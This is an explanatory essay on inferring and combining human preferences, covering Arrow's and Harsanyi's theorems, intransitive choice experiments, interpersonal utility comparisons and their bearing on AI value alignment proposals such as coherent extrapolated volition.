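People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions "normative" because they are partly about what counts as acting reasonably.

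Gorman and Armstrong give several examples of such assumptions, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that being angry is unpleasant, and that moral values matter more than tastes. For the smoker, it might be enough to assume that people usually mean what they say in calm moments. Without that assumption, "I want to quit" is just another piece of behaviour, and an anti-rational smoker would say it too.

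Evolution doesn't provide a more objective assumption. Animals that always did the opposite of what they needed would have died out, so we can infer that people's behaviour tended to help their ancestors survive and reproduce. But it doesn't follow that people want to survive and reproduce above all else, and many use contraception.

If we make weaker assumptions about how people choose, we can infer less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what works, and assumes only that their average performance eventually approaches the best possible. Their behaviour then generally reveals their favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. If we also assume that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a specific formula, we can infer how bad each mistake is from how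 often they make it. The paper notes that this formula is also unrealistic, because following it requires knowing the exact value of every action.

A poor assumption may not show up until circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If the smoker lights up on 80% of evenings, smoking gets about −0.2 and not smoking about −1.6. In a standard model of noisy choice, these rewards reproduce the 80%. But they combine the pleasure of a cigarette with the consequences the smoker expects, so they can give the wrong prediction if, say, a new treatment makes smoking less harmful. Experiments that change people's circumstances can sometimes separate the pleasure from the expected consequences, provided people are maximizing something, as the economist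 assumes.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the kind of impatience that can lead people to change their minds as a reward gets closer.

Suppose a walker values a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut shop at 6, and we divide each value by one plus the number of steps away. The donut shop is 4 steps away, and the cafe is 2 steps beyond it. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the donut shop 6/5, or 1.2, so the walker sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut shop is worth 6 and the cafe only 10/3, or about 3.3, so the walker goes in. A walker who foresaw this might take a 7-step route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop, because at the start the cafe would still be worth 10/8, or 1.25, which is more than the donut shop's 1.2.

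In one test, an imaginary walker ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking a detour on the way to the cafe. A model that treats deviations as random noise infers that the walker prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is close to the program's answer, but people were split roughly evenly.

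The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by considering only a few planners, all of which pursue what the person wants and none of which is anti-rational or indifferent. Evans and colleagues support these assumptions by comparing the program's answers with people's judgements, so the program reproduces some assumptions that people share but doesn't show that those assumptions are correct.

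The program also assumes an answer to the dispute over the smoker, because it defines the walker's preference as the value of each meal before any discount for delay. Under that definition, the attraction of a nearby donut is a distortion. Someone who thinks that people appreciate a donut properly only when it is in front of them would define the preference differently, and the data from the three walks could not refute that view.

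### Whether there is anything to recover

Alexey Turchin, another AI safety researcher, concludes more radically that "human values" are useful descriptions of people, not things that exist inside them. A mountain with three summits can count as one mountain or three, depending on how closely we look. Turchin thinks the same is true of a person's values, so there may be no single correct list of them.

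Turchin argues, in part, that circumstances often predict behaviour better than values do. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry stopped, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin also cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who found a correlation of at most about 0.3 between people's traits or past behaviour and what they do in a new situation.

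Turchin adds that people's values change while they remain the same person, and that people get many of their values from the groups they belong to. Short statements of value also predict little about behavior. Someone who says they like poetry might write it every day or never open a book of it, and filling in all the details would mean describing the whole mind.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone has a fixed list of values that explains all their behaviour, but weaker reasons to think that people have no values to find. There could be definite facts about what a person values even if those values can be listed in several ways. The theology students who hurried past may have cared about both the man and the people waiting for them, and the experiment doesn't show which they cared about more or whether they later regretted not stopping.

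Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't support Turchin's conclusion either, since something can exist even if an observer can't identify it. Alice knows whether she is playing for the money, even though her call doesn't reveal it. But even Joe may have no answer to whether he prefers cake to fruit when neither is at the front. The smoker could be like either of them. Someone who has regretted every cigarette for ten years has given us much better evidence of what they want than Joe has, assuming regret counts.

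## Combining conflicting values within one person

A person can accept several conflicting preferences as their own and still not know how to combine them. The canteen customer wants lunch to be tasty, cheap and healthy, and doesn't want to give up any of these standards. But each one produces a different ranking:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| By taste | Soup | Sandwich | Salad |
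| By price | Sandwich | Salad | Soup |
| By health | Salad | Soup | Sandwich |

The customer could compare two dishes at a time and prefer the one that wins on more standards. Soup beats the sandwich on taste and health, and the sandwich beats salad on taste and price. But salad beats soup on price and health, so these preferences form a circle, which no utility function can represent. Each ranking is consistent by itself, so the circle comes only from combining them. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in majority voting in 1785.

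### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that changing the voting method doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the result using five conditions. Each row of the table applies one condition to a single person's standards and gives a method that violates only that condition.

| Condition | Meaning inside one person | Method that violates only this condition |
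|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works however the standards rank the options | Majority comparison, used only when it gives no circle |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking | Majority comparison |
| Weak Pareto | An option that beats another on every standard ranks higher overall | Always ranking dishes alphabetically |
| Non-dictatorship | No standard always gets its way, whatever the others favour | Ranking by taste alone |
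| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two options depends only on how each standard orders those two | Giving points for each position |

Arrow's theorem is that no method of combining rankings satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two standards.

The points method shows how independence can fail. If a dish gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, all three dishes score 6. If the sandwich then gets worse and drops to last place on taste, salad moves up to second and scores 7. That puts salad ahead of soup, although every standard still ranks the two in the same order as before.

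How much this matters for one person depends on whether the conditions are reasonable when applied to that person's values. The economist James Buchanan objected to the ordering condition because it requires a society to be consistent in the way a person is. This objection doesn't apply to someone who claims that people have utility functions, since they already expect a person to have a consistent ranking.

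The philosopher Ruth Chang challenges weak Pareto by arguing that more of a good thing can make the whole worse, as when extra pleasure makes a life unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) reply in *Dimensions of value* that balance is then a standard too. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If the score for balance is minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100, so the second no longer matches or beats the first on every standard. This saves weak Pareto, but if we can add a standard whenever we need one, no example could refute it.

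The philosopher Susan Hurley rejects unrestricted domain when the standards are moral values, because a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank two given acts only one way. Hunger and habit are more like voters, because they can favour different dishes on different days. In any case, dropping unrestricted domain doesn't remove the circle at lunch, which appears even if the three rankings never change.

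Arrow defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives partly by arguing that nobody can observe a society's preferences about options it doesn't have. This defence is weaker for one person, because people can consult their own preferences about options they don't have.

Non-dictatorship is the least plausible of the five conditions when applied within one person. In an election it protects the other voters, but a customer who always chooses the tastiest dish, whatever its price, treats nobody unfairly.

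### Choosing a marriage partner

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people really form such circles. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, here called A, B and C. A was the most intelligent, followed by B and then C. B was the most beautiful, followed by C and then A. C was the richest, followed by A and then B. The students saw two partners at a time and had to pick one.

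Of the 62 students, 17 (27%) chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would if they preferred whichever partner ranked higher on two of the three standards. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately.

That conclusion is too strong for this evidence, since the other 45 students chose consistently. But carelessness alone doesn't explain the circles. If all the students had chosen by tossing coins, about eight would have formed a circle in the direction May expected and about eight in the opposite direction. Instead, all 17 circles went in the expected direction.

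The students may instead have used one standard at a time. A student who picks a standard at random for each choice has a two-thirds chance of choosing A over B, because A wins on intelligence and wealth. The same is true of B over C and of C over A. The chance of making all three choices is 8/27, so 62 such students would produce about 18 circles in this direction and only about two in the opposite direction. The number of circles therefore can't show whether some students counted wins or many switched between standards. A student who switches has a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes with the standard.

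In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a professor who meets a student at one of three places, A, B or C. Before each meeting, the student offers two of the places, and the professor picks the nearer one. The professor teaches in one building on Monday, another on Wednesday and a third on Friday, so the distances change. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over many meetings, the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though the professor's preferences are never circular on any given day.

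Switching between rankings can't explain every pattern of choices. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The exceptions cover at most 20% of occasions, so this person ranks A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time. If each ranking is consistent, they must choose A over C at least that often. If they do so only 70% of the time, some of their preferences must have been circular. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many datasets from people and animals, and found no more violations than chance would produce.

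Experimenters can still produce circles by choosing the options carefully. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal probability:

- First lottery: $2, $4 or $9
- Second lottery: $1, $6 or $8
- Third lottery: $3, $5 or $7

Three lotteries can be designed so that the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations of payoffs, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries based on this paradox and found that circular preferences could be the most common pattern, even after considering noise as an explanation. Genuinely circular preferences seem possible but uncommon overall.

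### Values without a common scale

May's students might have avoided circles by deciding how much beauty is worth how much wealth. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people can generally do this. They argue that there is no universal scale of value, only standards that apply in a particular context, which they call covering values. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this from incomparable options, such as careers in law and philosophy if neither is at least as good as the other.)

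In their example, a university has to choose between two job candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers) | 62 | 40 |
| Teaching rating out of 10 | 4 | 7 |

A is the better researcher and B is the better teacher. The university wants both good research and good teaching, but Walasek and Brown think there is no higher standard of "academic quality" for judging whether a lead of 22 in research outweighs a lead of 3 in teaching.

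They do allow trade-offs within one covering value. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate one standard deviation more extraverted but one less conscientious than another would then be the better teacher by 0.3 standard deviations.

If nobody can weigh research against teaching, a lead of 2 for A in research counts the same as a lead of 22. Only the candidates' ranking on each standard matters, so the university can either go by one standard or count how many standards each candidate wins.

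Counting wins can produce circles, as it did at lunch. It can also make a preference between two options depend on a third. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three apartments and seven standards:

| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent, parking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size, decoration | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Apartment 1 ranks first on three of the seven standards and the other two apartments on two each, so Apartment 1 wins. But if somebody else rents Apartment 2, Apartment 3 ranks above Apartment 1 on four of the seven. Walasek and Brown conclude that incommensurable values make such inconsistencies inevitable.

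Calling inconsistency "inevitable" overstates the case. A university that always puts research first, and considers teaching only to break ties, uses only rankings and still chooses consistently. Walasek and Brown can reply that the university has no higher standard for deciding which value comes first, but tradition or habit could set that order and the choices would still be consistent.

They also point out that some reversals are harmless. Someone who wants fries when hungry and sorbet when thirsty has changed covering values, not made a mistake. In experiments by other researchers, people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the centre. They could answer that they were unable to compare them, and did so almost 20% of the time. This suggests some everyday trade-offs are hard, though people usually did compare the apartments.

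### Weighing one standard against another

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, but people also seem to know how strongly they feel. The customer might like soup far more than the sandwich but care little about a small difference in price. Adding up these intensities would give each dish a total, so the customer's overall preferences couldn't be circular.

But adding them requires a common scale. Simply adding each job candidate's two scores gives a different winner if we express the same teaching ratings out of 100:

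| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| h-index plus teaching out of 10 | 66 | 47 |
| h-index plus teaching out of 100 | 102 | 110 |

Only the unit has changed, not the candidates. B deserves the job if one point on the 10-point teaching scale is worth more than about 7.3 points of h-index (22 divided by 3), and A deserves it if a point is worth less. We can't determine which is true from the two scores alone.

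We could try to avoid choosing an exchange rate by giving the best candidate on each standard a 1, the worst a 0 and the others a score in between. The totals then depend on who else applies:

| Third candidate | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h-index 18, teaching 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| h-index 40, teaching 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Neither newcomer beats A or B on anything, yet one gives the job to B and the other gives it to A.

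Amartya Sen proved a general version of this point in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measuring the strength of each voter's preferences does not avoid an impossibility result unless those strengths can be compared between voters. Within one person, they must be comparable between standards. Weighing the strength of preferences therefore escapes Arrow's theorem, but only if people have a common scale, and Walasek and Brown deny that they do.

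The customer could use less information by grading each dish as excellent, good, acceptable or poor on each standard, and ranking the dishes by their median grade. Applied to grades instead of rankings, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But it makes sense only if "good" means as much for price as it does for taste, which again requires comparing standards.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that people plainly do make such comparisons. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept, without hesitation, a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown answer that simple rules can produce the same choice without any weighing. She might, for example, ignore all tiny risks. We could test this rule by asking what risk of miscarriage she would accept for milder and more serious infections. If her limit rose smoothly with the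 danger of the infection, she would be weighing the two risks against each other.

Walasek and Brown don't find the neural evidence for a common scale persuasive, because brain activity could track how well an option meets whichever covering value matters at the time. Their explanation is plausible for two juices, which a monkey can compare by taste, but less so for money, trinkets and snacks.

### When one standard always wins

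A person can also be consistent without a common scale if one standard or process dominates, like the dictator in Arrow's theorem. Suppose taste always decides what the customer eats, and price matters only between equally tasty dishes. The customer's choices will then never form a circle, and adding a dish to the menu won't change their preference between two others. But no discount will persuade them to take even a slightly less tasty lunch. Few people would refuse every such discount, so complete dominance by one standard is probably rare.

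Even this customer might not have a utility function. If taste and price can vary continuously, no utility function can represent the customer's ranking, because it has the same structure as that of the person who always wants more apples and uses bananas only to break ties.

A more realistic possibility is that different processes dominate in different circumstances, as when someone in a hurry relies on habit instead of planning. The customer's choices would then be consistent among hurried lunches and among leisurely ones, but the hurried choices would conflict with the leisurely ones. If the customer instead always picks the option that wins on the most standards, circular preferences should appear even when the circumstances stay the same. Researchers would have to repeat the same choices under fixed conditions to tell the two explanations apart.

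A standard could agree with every choice a person makes without causing any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary committee member called Zelig, who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, Zelig and this neighbour always form a majority, so Zelig counts as a dictator under Arrow's definition despite having no influence. Likewise, a person's stated principles might match everything they do because they adjust the principles afterwards. To find out, we would have to change the person's mind about a principle and see whether their choices changed too.

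## Combining the values of many people

Arrow's theorem was originally about voters. It shows that their rankings alone cannot always be combined into a consistent group ranking under reasonable conditions. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a more encouraging result based on people's preferences between lotteries, which contain more information than a ranking of outcomes.

### Harsanyi's theorem

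Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- Society respects unanimous preference. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if someone also prefers it.

If all three hold, society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, and everyone has a positive weight. ("Society's ranking" can be anyone's judgement of what is best overall, such as a minister's.)

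*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about two people and some fruit, which we adapt here to lunches. Suppose Ann and Bob both like soup best and salad least, so we give soup a utility of 1 and salad a utility of 0 for each of them. A sandwich has a utility of 0.5 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob. For society, we set the utility of both getting salad at 0 and of both getting soup at 1. We want to find society's utility for both getting a sandwich.

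Consider two ways of using a coin toss to decide what they eat:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | Sandwich for both | Salad for both |
| Second plan | Sandwich for Ann, salad for Bob | Salad for Ann, sandwich for Bob |

Under either plan, Ann has an even chance of a sandwich or a salad, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent between the plans, so society must be too. Salad for both has zero utility, so the first plan's expected utility is half of society's utility for two sandwiches. The second plan's expected utility is half of society's utility for Ann's sandwich alone plus half its utility for Bob's alone. Since the plans have equal expected utility, society's utility for two sandwiches is the sum of its utilities for each one alone.

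Suppose society's utility is 0.4 when Ann has soup and Bob has salad, and 0.6 when Bob has soup and Ann has salad. Ann finds a sandwich as good as a 50% chance of soup and a 50% chance of salad, so if Bob has salad, society's utility for Ann's sandwich is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Likewise, its utility for Bob's sandwich is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Society's utility when both have sandwiches is therefore 0.68, which is a weighted sum of Ann's 0.5 and Bob's 0.8.

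This proof assumes that any lunch for Ann can go with any lunch for Bob. Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind from the start but did not state it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because ethics can deal with imaginary cases.

The premises are more controversial. Ann and Bob always eat the same lunch under the first plan, while one of them always does worse under the second. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise. They can prefer the first plan even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two.

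The economist Peter Diamond criticized the second premise in 1967. Suppose there is one sandwich left, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. By the independence axiom, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the toss is fairer. As with the last apple in the basket, we could treat "Bob lost a fair toss" and "Bob never had a chance" as different outcomes. But because society must be indifferent whenever Ann and Bob are, this difference can count only if it matters to one of them.

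### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the sum come from preferences between lotteries and need not measure well-being. Suppose, for example, that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being:

| Well-being of Ann and Bob | Total well-being | Total utility |
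|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian would find these outcomes equally good. A society that satisfies all three premises and weights Ann and Bob equally would prefer the first.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen's view that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. Greaves quotes Harsanyi's reply that if Sen agreed that society should maximize a weighted sum of utilities, then refusing to call those utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

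The square root affects people's own gambles as well as society's choices. A guaranteed 5 units of well-being has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 10 units or none has an expected utility of only 1.58. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important even if Sen is right, because it connects the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. Society should maximize total well-being if people should be neutral about gambles with their own well-being, and give priority to the worse off if people should be cautious. Neutrality seems implausible at first, because it means that staking all your well-being on an even chance of double or nothing is as good as keeping what you have.

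Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a definite scale before decision theory provided one. Suppose someone finds four years with a bad back as good as three healthy years, which suggests that a year with a bad back is worth 0.75 of a healthy one. The same person might accept at most a 10% risk of death in return for a cure, which suggests a value of 0.9. Similarly, "twice the size" could mean that one box is twice as long as another or that it has twice the volume. If nothing in the ordinary meaning of "well-being" makes one method correct, Harsanyi was free to choose the second, which uses lotteries.

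This is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism". It doesn't help a minister decide how much to do for people who are worse off, because the same policy can count as maximizing the total on one scale and as giving priority to the worse off on another.

### Why choices do not fix the weights

Even if utility measures well-being for each person separately, society still needs a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Suppose Ann and Bob are going out together, either to a museum (X) or to the beach (Y).

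| | Museum (X) | Beach (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum with Bob's utilities doubled | 1 | 1.2 |

The museum has the higher sum at first. But the unit of Bob's utility scale is arbitrary, so we can double all of Bob's utilities without changing any choice Bob would make, even between lotteries. The beach then has the higher sum. Even if we knew everything Ann and Bob would ever choose, we could not tell which version is right.

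Only the unit of Bob's scale affects the ranking, since adding 10 to all his utilities would raise both sums by 10 and leave the museum ahead. A utilitarian therefore has to compare people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are to begin with. The philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring whoever is worst off instead requires comparing people's levels of well-being, but not the size of their gains.

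Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the missing comparison. We worked out the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 from a minister's ranking of lunches for Ann and Bob, but those weights describe the minister's judgement. Another minister could satisfy all three premises with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Greaves concludes that the theorem supports, at most, a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle is hard to deny, but we can apply it only if we already know when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

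### Robbins and the imagined exchange

In the early 1930s, most English economists accepted an argument for redistribution. The more money people have, the less they value another pound, so taking a pound from a rich person and giving it to a poor one increases total satisfaction. Robbins (1932) objected that the first step describes how one person values each additional pound, and doesn't show that a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does.

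If two observers disagree about whether A prefers bread to beer, they can ask A or watch what A buys. They have no similar way to settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B does from £2,000. A and B might each claim to feel more, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that checking their bloodstreams would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone claimed that members of their own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, we might find this hateful, but we could not prove it wrong. Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, as long as nobody called this a scientific finding.

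Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, answers that we make such comparisons all the time and that they can be mistaken without being meaningless. If you can't use your ticket to a Mozart concert, you might give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most. To judge this, you imagine being at the concert with each friend's tastes, not your own. Harsanyi writes the idea as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

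Here A_i is person *i*'s situation, and R_i lists the traits that explain *i*'s tastes, such as genes, upbringing and experience. The function V represents psychological laws and is the same for everyone. Because R_i accounts for all the differences between people, V puts their utilities on one scale. Nobody knows V exactly, so our estimates will often be wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds. Harsanyi admits that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, if some people claim to love a kind of abstract art that you can't enjoy despite your best efforts, you may never find out whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

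Harsanyi also used the imagined exchange in a second argument for adding utilities. An impartial observer chooses between outcomes knowing only that they have an equal chance of becoming each person, with that person's tastes. Suppose the observer assigns a utility of 1 to being Ann at the museum, 0.6 to being Bob at the beach, and 0 to the other two combinations. The museum then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the beach 0.3, so the observer chooses the museum. Another observer, who thinks Bob would enjoy the beach twice as much, gets 0.6 for the beach and chooses it instead. Imagining the exchange therefore determines which outcome is better only if observers agree about what it is like to be Ann and Bob.

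In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, no psychological law could settle whether one person is better off than another. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarizes that argument, and Hausman has called the summary accurate. Psychology can explain why Bob came to love the beach, but comparing his welfare with Ann's would also require a law connecting each person's preferences to some neutral measure of how well the world satisfies them. Hausman sees no evidence that could establish such a law. An observer who would rather be Bob at the beach than Ann at the museum because Bob is better off must already have compared their welfare.

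This objection is much less serious if welfare is a feeling. If Bob is in agony and Ann has a mild headache, most people would conclude from their faces, voices and injuries that Bob is suffering more. Robbins could reply that this is a convention, but we would find it almost impossible to give up. It is more useful for comparing pains like these than for comparing how much people value museums and beaches.

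### Range normalization and brain signals

Another way to find a common unit is to give everyone's scale the same length. Under range normalization, also known as the zero-one rule, the best thing a person can conceive of gets a 1 and the worst gets a 0. Suppose Ann's original utilities run from −4 to 6, and Bob's run from −1 to 1. Choosing the museum gives Ann a gain of 1 out of a range of 10, or 0.1. Choosing the beach gives Bob a gain of 0.6 out of a range of 2, or 0.3, so the beach wins. Doubling Bob's utilities no longer changes the result, because it also doubles his range.

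People usually defend this rule as a fair way to treat everyone equally, but Hausman argues that anyone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences has to accept it. On that view, two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied.

The rule can give strange results. Suppose Bob learns about space travel, which he would love so much that the top of his scale rises from 1 to 5. The beach is now worth only 0.6 out of 6, or 0.1, the same as the museum is to Ann, although Bob will enjoy the beach as much as before. A reader of the summary also objects that a bacterium's change from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's, at least if bacteria have preferences. Hausman thinks such results show that welfare is not preference satisfaction, rather than that the rule compares satisfied preferences wrongly.

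A brain signal might provide a unit for comparing people's utility that does not depend on imagination. Kaosu Matsumori (松森), in *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, describes an fMRI experiment in which activity in the vmPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex changed more per yen in people from poorer households. In a separate study, participants acting as impartial observers judged that a yen brings roughly twice as much utility to people with household incomes at or below the median as to people above it. The scans and the judgements agreed in a statistical comparison. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) supports further work on this method. According to its *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023), the reason is to better measure how good policies are for whole groups.

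The agreement is encouraging, but it supports the method only if the observers' judgements are correct, which Robbins doubted. It also concerns two large groups, so it doesn't show that a scan could compare Ann with Bob. Robbins's remark about blood applies almost literally to fMRI, because the scanner measures blood oxygen. One person's signal may be larger than another's because their blood vessels differ. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, therefore requires researchers to show that a signal represents value in the same way in different people, or to model how it differs.

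Neurons that adapt to the range of values on offer make this harder. If poorer people are used to smaller sums, their neurons may respond more to each yen because a yen is a larger part of their usual range. The brain would then be doing a kind of range normalization, and using the signal to compare people would leave open the same question as using the zero-one rule: whether equal shares of two people's ranges are equally good for them.

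Other signals have similar problems. In 2002, Zizzo reviewed the evidence in *Neurobiological measurements of cardinal utility* and concluded that neither dopamine nor electrical stimulation of the brain provides a general measure of utility. Dopamine seemed to mark events as important or to help the brain learn. Zhu adds that even a perfect measurement would not show which quantity in the brain matters for welfare.

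### When people have no utility function

So far we have assumed that Ann and Bob each have a utility function and that the only difficulty is comparing the two functions. The experiments on individual choice suggest that many people don't have a utility function.

Harsanyi's first premise gives each person a single ranking of lotteries, but people's rankings can depend on the question they are asked. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but both put a higher price on the unlikely prize. Society must then rank the likely prize higher if it respects their choices, but the unlikely one higher if it respects their prices. A planner could decide to use only choices, and the theorem might then apply, but the resulting sum would depend on that decision.

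People who make the Allais choices cause a different problem. They may have one stable ranking, but it violates independence. If everyone makes these choices, a society that respects unanimous preference has to make them too, so it also violates independence. The second and third premises then contradict each other, so society has to give up one of them.

**Incomplete preferences** violate the completeness axiom in the first premise. Suppose Ann definitely prefers the museum but can't say by how much, so that any utility gain between 0.2 and 1 fits her preferences between lotteries. Bob's gain from the beach is exactly 0.6. The museum's total utility could be anywhere from 0.4 higher to 0.4 lower than the beach's. Even with an agreed unit for comparing Ann and Bob, society cannot rank the two outings unless someone decides for Ann how strong her preference is.

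Society could leave the pair unranked, which means giving up completeness in the second premise as well. Eckersley recommends this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. When such a system can't rank its options, it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for an option that is clearly better. None of these is ideal, and doing nothing may be worse than either of the options the system couldn't rank.

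Leaving a pair of options unranked also doesn't always remove a contradiction. Suppose our principles imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If we leave only C and A unranked, transitivity still makes A better than C. Eckersley proves that we have to leave at least two of the pairs in such a cycle unranked.

**Conflict between impulse and reflection.** Suppose everyone in an office is a smoker who wants to quit. In the morning they would all vote to remove the cigarette machine, and in the evening to keep it. Each preference could belong to a complete and consistent ranking, so the planner can satisfy the first premise by picking either one. The problem is with the third premise, that the planner should respect unanimous preferences. This is a good principle because people's preferences usually reflect what they want for themselves, but here we don't know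 which of the two preferences does.

We could apply the theorem to each smoker by treating their morning and evening selves as two people. This would give each smoker a single utility function, provided their overall ranking satisfies the axioms. But we would have to weight the two selves, and the smoker's choices don't provide a neutral weighting, because the balance between impulse and reflection changes during the day.

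### Counting considered preferences

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed counting only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making decisions. If the smokers' evening votes depend on a false belief, for example, correcting it might leave only the wish to quit. Harsanyi also excluded hostile preferences, such as those from envy or malice.

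The main objection is that removing mistakes from people's choices may not leave a ranking that satisfies the axioms. For example, a cafeteria customer might reason perfectly but still take whichever dessert is at the front. An economist who fills in the missing parts of the ranking adds their own values to the sum.

Harsanyi's proposal works best when a clear factual mistake leads people to make choices they disagree with. If Ann wants the museum and Bob wants the beach even after both have considered everything, we still need a common unit to compare the strength of their preferences.

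### Extrapolating what people would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on these wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that it would need strong agreement before making a major change.

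This goes further than correcting beliefs, because it allows people's values to change. A person who has never thought much about animals might come to care about them after years of reading and conversation, and the AI would take that into account now.

The main objection is that different people's extrapolated wishes may not agree, and even one person's may depend on how the extrapolation is done. Someone who reads a persuasive defence of family loyalty before the arguments for impartial charity might end up with different values than if they had read them in the opposite order. The condition "if they knew more" doesn't specify an order, and asking what order people would want doesn't settle it, because the answer may depend on what they have already read.

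*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, uses the theorem to argue that an AI combining many people's values should have no separate term for equality in its utility function. Our intuitions about distributing goods may mislead us when we apply them to utility. An extra $100 usually brings more utility to a poor person than to a rich one, so a bonus for equality could count the same consideration twice.

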